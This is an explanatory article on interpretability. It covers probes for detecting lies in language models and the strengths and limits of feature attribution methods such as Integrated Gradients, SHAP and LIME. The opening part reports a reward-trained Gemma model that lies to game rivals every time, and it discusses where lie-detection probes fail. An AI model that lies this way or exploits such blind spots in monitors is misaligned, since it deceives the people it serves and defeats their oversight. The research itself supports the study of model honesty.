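Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, and it then lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

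The comparison shows that the secret value was still decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The model may have kept a copy of the value from its instructions, but in a variant where it had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a probe also reached 1.000 in the later layers. These probe results don't show whether the model uses the decoded direction. Adding that direction to the vectors of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

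Training only on truthful conversations doesn't always produce a reversed probe. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, probes trained this way still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another experiment, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B both scored perfectly on conversations with allies, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

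### Better training data

Probes for lies may still work despite these failures, because training data can separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it, as the negated statements, the instructions to answer wrongly and the conversations with rivals all did. A large dataset isn't enough. Of the earlier probes, the one trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the most training data, with 129,776 replies, and still scored 0.032 on the compliance test.

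Adding variety without targeting a particular confusion has had mixed results. Cooney and colleagues took the probe based on honest and dishonest instructions and retrained it with more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on prompted lies. They also tested the original probe on models trained further to conceal a behaviour. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them well.

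Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues found in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) that more flexible probes trained on a very broad collection of true and false statements detected lies well, including lies by the kind of models on which Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly. The probes target statements that the model believes to be false. The researchers don't claim to detect an intention to deceive, or statements that are true but misleading.

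### A useful detector or a measurement?

A lie detector is useful if it makes few enough errors in the setting where people use it, even if it responds to something other than lying. To count as a measurement of lying, its score must also track lying when the wording, topic and instructions change.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer correctly in other settings. Of the 139 lies in the dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the model's vectors, has an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset, but it also flags every honest "I do not know".

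Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They had calculated several directions from the average vectors of deceptive and honest characters. In Llama's middle layer, these directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions could.

They also calculated a direction for knowledge, using 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The same scripted denials followed every question, so the wording of the reply could not separate the two groups. This direction distinguished lies from identical honest denials in two of four models, narrowly did so in a third and failed in the fourth. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of topic.

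Cooney and colleagues make a related distinction between a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they can help find problems alongside other tools, and a signal that only correlates with lying may be enough for that. The strong hope is that they can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. The strong hope is hard to test because researchers must know what the model believes before they can label its statement a lie, and finding that out is already a form of lie detection.

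When lies are rare, even a probe with a good error rate can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, and that a probe catches 73% of them while flagging 1% of the honest answers. It flags 73 lies and 99 honest answers, so a flag is a good reason to check an answer but not enough to conclude that the model lied.

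## What does an attribution score measure, and what can it not guarantee?

Probes can show what information a model's vectors contain. Researchers use attribution scores to estimate how much each word of a text contributed to a particular output, which probes can't show. If the word "boring" has a score of 0.5 in a film review, that might mean that the model's confidence would fall by 0.5 without the word, or that the word gets half the credit for the difference between the model's output for this review and its output for an empty one. One of these claims can be true while the other is false.

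A function with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network that calculates

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for the words "boring" and "awful" in a review, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and f is a model's confidence that the review is negative. This confidence rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1, so either word alone raises it to 1. The review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

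### Gradients and leave-one-out scores

The gradient for input i is written

∂f/∂xᵢ

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the point where the function becomes flat, so both gradients are zero. A common variant multiplies each gradient by its input, which also gives zero.

In BERT, each number in a token's vector has its own gradient. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021) combines these gradients into one score per token by taking the length of the gradient vector. A length is never negative, so this score can't show whether a token counts for or against the model's answer.

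The leave-one-out score is

f(x) − f(x without input i)

Without "boring", the output is f(0, 1) = 1, so the score of "boring" is 1 − 1 = 0. The score of "awful" is zero for the same reason.

All these zeros are correct, because no tiny change to the inputs and no single removal affects the output. But the two words do matter, since removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation. It can also hide the importance of "author" and "admires" when both words show that a subject is singular.

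### Integrated Gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wanted a method that avoids giving a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. They compare the input x with a reference input x′, which should represent the absence of any signal. They argue that if the two inputs differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test whenever the function is flat at x.

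Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference input to the actual input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

With (0, 0) as the reference input, the points on the line are (α, α), and their coordinates sum to 2α. Both gradients are 1 on the first half of the line, where the sum is below 1, and 0 on the second half, where the function is flat. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance, 1 − 0, gives each word a score of ½.

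If the reference input is (1, 0), "boring" is already present, so its distance is 1 − 1 = 0 and its score is zero. "Awful" also scores zero, because the sum is at least 1 at every point (1, α) on the line, which makes the gradient for "awful" zero. Neither word gets any credit, even though the model and the review haven't changed.

Both results are consistent with a property called completeness, which Integrated Gradients always has:

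sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores divide up the change in the model's output from the reference input to the actual one. That change is 1 − 0 = 1 with the first reference input and 1 − 1 = 0 with the second, so in the second case the scores add up to 0.

Developers approximate the integral by averaging gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Developers can check the approximation using completeness, since the scores should add up to the difference in output. The method also helped find errors. In a model that sorted questions by answer type, high scores showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

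Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also uses a reference input, but it needs only one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different scores to two networks that have the same output for every possible input. That is a flaw if the scores should describe which inputs affect the output, but different scores may be appropriate if they should describe how each network calculates the output.

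### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP. The idea is to start with no inputs, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. Since the change depends on which inputs are already present, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

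φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that don't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The review's two words, "boring" and "awful", can be added in two orders. In each order, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word's Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = ½. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead, both Shapley values are zero. Shapley values therefore depend on the reference input, as Integrated Gradients scores do.

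The two methods agree here, but Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where they differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs (1, 3) and reference input (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ credit for the whole change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the reference to the input, so only x₁ affects the output. The Shapley calculation instead switches each input from its reference value to its actual value in one step. The minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched, so the second one gets all the credit, and each gets ½ when averaged over the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

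The number of sets in the formula doubles with each additional word, so in practice developers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders or sets.

### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which replaces the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. For a text, LIME removes random sets of words, runs the original model on each shortened version, and fits a linear function to the results:

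g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if the version contains word i and 0 if it does not. The coefficients φ₁ to φₙ are the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise

Σ weight(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for complexity

with larger weights for versions that are closer to the original text. A score is thus the slope of a straight-line approximation to the model in some neighbourhood of the input.

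The review has four versions. The output is 0 for the version without either word, (0, 0), and 1 for the other three, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the full review has a weight of 1, the weight halves with each removed word, and there is no penalty. The best fit is then g = 4/9 + z₁/3 + z₂/3, so each word gets a score of ⅓. With equal weights, each would get ½. If the version without either word had almost no weight, both scores would be close to zero, because the output is 1 for all the other versions.

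The fit is also imperfect, since g is about 1.11 for the full review, while the model's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee show that a particular choice of weights makes this kind of regression calculate Shapley values. The full and the empty text get infinite weight, which forces g to match the model exactly on both. For the review, φ₀ is then 0 and the two scores must add up to 1, so each is ½. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out another weakness of LIME. The versions are a random sample, so a new sample can produce different scores.

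| Method | "boring" | "awful" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | Effect of removing one word |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | Share of the change from (0, 0), along a straight line |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | Share of the change from (1, 0), along a straight line |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
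| LIME, weights halved per removed word | ⅓ | ⅓ | Slope of a linear approximation |

All of these rows are correct. Two methods may disagree about a real model because one of them is a poor approximation, or because they measure different things.

### Reference inputs for text

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference input by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A blank background is an obvious choice for a picture of a handwritten digit, but text has no obvious equivalent.

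To make the reference input, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each token's vector with zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance. However, no token in the vocabulary has this vector, so the model has never processed such an input. They recommend checking that the model's output for the reference input is close to zero. For their translation model, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set the other tokens' vectors to zero.

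*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options, including the average input, a random example from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. With BERT, developers can also use the marker that hides words during training, which is at least part of the input the model was trained on. Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes averaged the scores from several reference inputs. For DNA, they produced these by shuffling the original sequence.

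The choice of reference input can change which words get credit. Suppose a model classifies "The film was awful" as negative, and the reference input is "The film was wonderful". The first three token vectors are the same in both sentences, so Integrated Gradients gives those words zero and assigns the entire difference in the model's output to "awful". With a reference input of zeros, all four words can get a share. Each set of scores explains why the model's output for this review differs from its output for the reference input, which is a positive review in the first case and a blank in the second.

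Shapley values raise the same problem in another form, because computing v(S) means running the model with words missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to do this. The simplest fills the gaps from one fixed reference input. The second fills them with values from other examples, regardless of which words remain, and averages the outputs. The third does the same, but only with examples that contain the remaining words.

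The second and third can give different answers even for a trivial model. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains "Hong" and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that half of all texts contain "Hong Kong" and the rest contain neither word. The table shows the average output for a text with both words when only some of them are known.

| Words present | Gaps filled from any text | Gaps filled from matching texts |
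|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Hong" only | 1 | 1 |
| "Kong" only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the gaps are filled from any text, "Hong" gets 0.5 and "Kong" gets 0. When they are filled only from matching texts, each gets 0.25, even though the model doesn't use "Kong" at all. Filling from any text is better for finding out which words the model uses, but it requires running the model on unnatural texts that contain "Kong" without "Hong". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using matching texts. To make the calculation practical, they suggest assuming that the inputs are independent of one another, which is equivalent to filling the gaps from any text.

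This weakens a common argument for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of their kind with three properties:

- The scores and a constant add up to the model's output.
- Missing inputs get a score of zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its score doesn't fall.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a similar result under slightly different conditions. Both proofs take the method of removing inputs as given. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that researchers remove inputs in many ways and get very different results, so the theorem doesn't single out one set of scores for a model. They also note that some versions give credit to inputs the model never uses, as in the "Hong Kong" example.

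Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report these choices with the scores. A reader who doesn't know the choices can't tell what a score of 0.5 for "boring" means.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. If income has a positive score in a loan decision, an applicant may conclude that a higher income would improve their chances. If a feature has a score of zero, an auditor may conclude that the model ignores it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither conclusion is safe for any method with two particular properties.

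SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, in its more general form, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

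The proof also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the output does within that range, the class must include models that behave this way there and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

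Suppose that someone has to decide from the score alone whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Let p be the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which this person does worst, and q the same for falling models. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

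A feature's attribution score can satisfy completeness without showing whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with a current value of 1 and a reference value of 0. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the reference value to 1 at the current value, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x from its current value raises A's output and lowers B's. Someone who sees only the scores has to treat the models alike. If they answer "rising" with probability h, they are right about A with probability h and about B with probability 1 − h, so their average accuracy is 1/2 whatever h is.

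The full proof generalises this construction to any behaviour near the current value and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues build a model that has both by adjusting its output at values further away. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if the output depends on only one feature, that feature must get the same score as it would in a model with no others.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that scores mislead people about a typical model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, and found that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of these models. They also tested trained networks on eight datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in nearly all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data,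 but not on images.

The theorem's first assumption fails for text if each word is simply present or absent. Token vectors can vary continuously, but a small change to a vector doesn't turn one word into another. Even when the assumption fails, the same false conclusions are still possible. Suppose a model rates how positive a text is and gives "not bad" a rating of 1, "bad" alone −1, and both "not" alone and an empty text 0. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the rating by 1, and adding it after "not" raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet removing "bad" from "not bad" lowers the rating from 1 to 0. The review with "boring" and "awful" shows the reverse, because each word has a Shapley value of ½ but removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

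### Equally good models with different rankings

The second impossibility result compares several models instead of several behaviours. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May, consider rankings of features by their importance to a model. They show that a ranking can't have all three of the following properties:

- It is faithful, which here means that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution score for the first is higher.
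- It is stable, which means that the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- It is complete, which means that it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

"Complete" and "faithful" have unusual meanings here. Whether a ranking is complete doesn't depend on whether the scores add up to the output. A faithful ranking only has to follow the attribution scores, even if they don't reflect what the model computed.

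The proof's only assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives the first a higher score and some other model gives the second a higher score. Suppose that model A gives income a higher score than the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and model B does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first. If it puts income first and is stable, it also puts income first for B, so it isn't faithful to B. Putting the debt ratio first fails for A in the same way. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program.

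The proof follows almost directly from the assumption, so the important question is when the assumption holds. Suppose two features are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping their columns would leave every statistical pattern the same. If a model relies more on the first feature, a copy with the two inputs swapped is just as accurate and relies more on the second. Training could produce either model unless the method favours one feature by design.

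Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast tumour data. A perimeter and an area measurement had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were arbitrary. Some of the instability came from splitting the data differently for each model. When the researchers kept the data fixed, the number of unstable pairs of measurements fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

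Correlation between two features isn't enough to make their ranking unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, but none had an unstable order because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Their abstract's claim that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too strong. Still, the problem is common. In 52 of 77 public datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of models.

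One option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues average the scores from many models and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. This can take many models. For the perimeter and the area, averages of 25 models still disagreed about the order 30% of the time. They report no disagreement for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there may have been just one such average. More importantly, an average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, and it can be wrong about the particular model that a bank or hospital uses.

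Neighbouring words in a text are often correlated too, but it is less clear how much the result matters for transformers. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times on film reviews and ranked the tokens by attention. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this preliminary evidence, partly because attention weights are not attribution scores. Wu and Ong trained BERT twice on each of four sets of reviews or tweets. The gradient scores of the two versions were similar but not the same, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. Both studies started training from an existing language model, so models trained from scratch might differ more.

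### Direct tests of one model

Neither theorem rules out answering a specific question about one fixed model. If an auditor wants to know how the model that rejected an applicant ranks income and debt, it doesn't matter that another model would rank them differently. Caraker and colleagues agree that such a ranking is correct for that model, though it may not hold after retraining.

Completeness and linearity do not guarantee that the scores will help an auditor answer their question, and a simpler method is sometimes better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably show whether a model is sensitive to a change in one feature, if the change is small enough. Methods with completeness and linearity may do no better than guessing at this, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves at the reference inputs, far from the input being explained.

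For larger changes, the most reliable approach is to make the change and run the model again. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, a user wants to know whether an image classifier responds to a watermark that covers ten pixels. They ask whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If there is a limit on how quickly the output can change, about 20,000 runs with random changes are enough to detect such a response with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

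For the review with "boring" and "awful", four runs cover every combination of keeping or removing the two words. They show that either word is sufficient and neither is necessary, which no pair of scores in the table can show. A 20-word text has more than a million shortened versions, so a researcher has to choose which removals to test before running the model. As with altered vectors, some shortened texts may be unlike anything the model normally receives.

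## How can an attribution be tested when the right answer is unknown?

An auditor with a specific question can often answer it by changing the input and running the model again. But a developer who wants to use an attribution method on thousands of texts needs to know whether its scores are right in general, and nobody has a list of correct scores for a trained model. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect tests, each of which can catch some errors and miss others.

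### Removal tests and damaged text

The most common test is comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues used it to compare four rankings of words. The table shows the results on the five datasets for which they used a BERT-based model.

| Dataset | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
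| Film reviews | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

LIME did best on all five, but it had an advantage because it computes its scores by removing words, much as the test does.

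A more basic objection to deleting words is that the model wasn't trained on the texts this produces. If someone deletes "awful" from "The film was awful", the model's confidence may fall because the decisive word is gone, or because "The film was" is a fragment unlike any review in its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input, not what the word normally does. A result from DeYoung and colleagues could be an example. On MultiRC, the model was on average 0.08 more confident in its answer when given only LIME's top-ranked tokens than when given the whole passage. This may have been because the rest of the passage contained evidence against the answer, or because the model is overconfident about fragments, and the test can't distinguish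 between these explanations.

Comparing a ranking with a random one helps somewhat, since both tests remove the same number of tokens. But the damage to the sentence may still differ, because losing three nouns can be more disruptive than losing three articles.

In the Remove and Retrain (ROAR) test, Hooker and co-workers remove the top-ranked features from the data and train a new model on what remains. Incomplete inputs are then no longer outside the model's training distribution. If the new model is still less accurate than the original, the removed features must have carried information that the remaining ones lack.

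However, the retrained model may not use the same features as the original. Suppose that "awful" and "boring" always occur together in negative reviews, and that the original model used only "awful". If "awful" is removed, the retrained model can learn to use "boring" and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct attribution to "awful" as a failure. ROAR is better suited to finding which features a task requires than which ones a particular model used. Retraining is also impossible for people without access to the model they want to explain, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

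Another reply is to train the model on masked text from the start, so that it learns to handle missing words. The removal test then applies to the same model that people use. But the model may also infer the missing word from context. After "The film was dull, slow and", it can predict another negative word, so masking "awful" may hardly change its classification even if it relies on "awful" whenever the word is visible. Masking measures what a word adds to its context, which can understate the model's reliance on it.

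### Scrambling the model's weights

Randomisation checks avoid damaged text by changing the model instead. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and co-workers reason that a model's parameters, or weights, contain what it has learned, so a useful attribution should change when the weights do. They give the example of a linear function:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂), so replacing its weights, 3 and −1, with random numbers changes the gradient. For a neural network, the check compares the trained model's attribution scores with the scores after randomisation. Researchers can randomise all the weights at once, the layers cumulatively, or only one layer. A second check compares the scores from a model trained on the correct labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. Since the two models have learned different things,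 their scores should differ.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the checks showed that the results of two popular methods for images, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Both had done well on other tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, unlike these two, do respond to randomised weights. With Integrated Gradients, randomising only the last layer of an image classifier reduced the rank correlation between the scores before and after to almost zero.

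The outcome also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, because it highlighted the right object and its maps for the trained model differed from those for a random one. When a picture contains only one object, a method has little else to highlight, so similar maps for two models are weaker evidence that the method ignores the model.

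Randomisation checks can't confirm that a method is right. If we multiplied every gradient by −1, the scores would change with the weights exactly as before, but each would have the wrong sign.

### Planting a known answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created a known right answer by giving the model an easy rule to learn. Real classifiers often pick up such rules, known as shortcuts. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating like "3 out of 10".

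The researchers invented tokens that did not occur in the original data and inserted them into copies of real examples. The tokens determined the label of each copy in one of three ways:

- A single token, A or B, gives the label.
- A or B gives the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- Both A and B are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They added these copies to three datasets, making each one 20% larger, and trained BERT and a recurrent network on the mixture. In the second and third cases, they also put single invented tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, because the model might otherwise have learned to treat any text with an unfamiliar token as a special case.

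Before testing attribution methods, Bastings and colleagues checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test sets where every example contained a shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data alone were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most 0.6 points on average, which suggests that the models otherwise worked much as before.

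A good attribution method should then rank the planted tokens first. One measure is the share of planted tokens that appear in the top k positions, where k is the number of planted tokens. If planted tokens A and B determine the label together and a method ranks them first and seventh, only one is in the top two, so the score is 0.5. The other measure is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token, here 7.

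Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, and versions that earlier researchers had dismissed sometimes beat the ones they recommended. One that had been considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The results also depended on small decisions, such as whether to start from the model's probabilities or the scores they are computed from, how to turn a gradient vector into one number, and which reference input to use. A developer therefore can't assume that a method's published ranking will hold for another model or another version of the method.

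Testing a method on a model trained to follow a planted rule gives stronger evidence than a removal test, because the researchers know which tokens determined the model's answer. But the test covers only rules about particular words, so a method that finds an invented token may still fail when the model combines many ordinary words. We also can't plant a known answer in a model that someone else has already trained.

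### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues compared four attribution methods on the same BERT model and film review. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any token, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

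Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that scores from different methods could not be compared. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One had seen a loan rejection where bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one explanation and against it in another.

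Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose one method's top three words are "awful", "boring" and "plot", and another method's are "boring", "awful" and "acting". The lists share two of their three words, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement also requires a shared word to have the same position in both lists, so it is 0.

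Six methods tested on four datasets often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

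Two attribution methods may disagree because they measure different things, but a user who can't say what each one measures has no reason to prefer either.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that attribution methods agree about it more, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting the developer controls. Such a model may be easier to explain, but agreement doesn't prove that the attributions are correct, because the methods could be making the same mistake. Checking for that requires a test that doesn't use another attribution method as its standard.

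### Text that the model writes itself

A classifier produces one label, but current language models produce long texts, and each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written. Suppose that a prompt contains two sentences:

1. Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens.
2. She gives away 5 pens.

The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". The first sentence of the prompt affects the answer mostly through the 12 in the model's own first line. A method that measures only direct influence from the prompt will underestimate that sentence's effect.

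Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a correction called CAGE. For each sentence the model writes, an existing attribution method scores all the earlier sentences, including the model's own. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. The result is a graph in which each sentence has weighted links to the sentences before it. If the table A contains the weights, the total influence along all paths is

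A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, suppose the line "3 × 4 = 12" draws 0.9 of its weight from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.1 from the second. The final line draws 0.1 from the first sentence, 0.4 from the second and 0.5 from "3 × 4 = 12". Direct influence alone would give the two sentences 0.1 and 0.4. With the indirect path, the first gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and the second 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

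Walker and Ewetz applied this correction to five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and measured the share of relevant sentences whose credit was within 50% of an equal portion. CAGE improved this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest improvement was from 0.20 to 0.46, and the best result was 0.64, so even with the correction, relevant sentences often got too little or too much credit.

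The 40% figure comes from a test that assumes the model needed every relevant sentence about equally. If the model guessed the answer from one sentence, the attribution scores would do badly on this test even if they described the model perfectly. Removal tests don't make this assumption. Walker and Ewetz replaced the highest-scoring prompt sentences with end-of-text markers and measured how much less likely the original output became. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average gains of 16% on maths problems and 11% on two other datasets. But a prompt full of end-of-text markers is the kind of unfamiliar input that critics of removal tests object to. One of the five methods reduces this problem in its own calculations by substituting text from another language model.

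The graph also gives a score of zero to any sentence that made the answer less likely, so a user can't see that the model gave its answer despite contrary evidence. Walker and Ewetz report that allowing negative scores made the results much worse. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

Most of these methods need the model's probabilities or gradients, which companies may not provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a closed model's prompts and answers, then use it to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a chosen sentence of the answer. They call these estimates observational, not causal. A prompt sentence may fit an answer well even if the model never used that sentence.

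### Testing SHAP on internal features

Researchers also apply attribution methods to parts of a model instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP can identify the features that matter, using a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

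They first trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews by these features, and used SHAP to divide the probe's output among them. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last token, and measured the change in the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". If the SHAP scores accurately reflect how GPT-2 uses the features, those with large scores should have large effects, and those with positive scores should increase this difference. The table gives rank correlations across 116 features, with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences.

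| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, nonlinear probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, nonlinear probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

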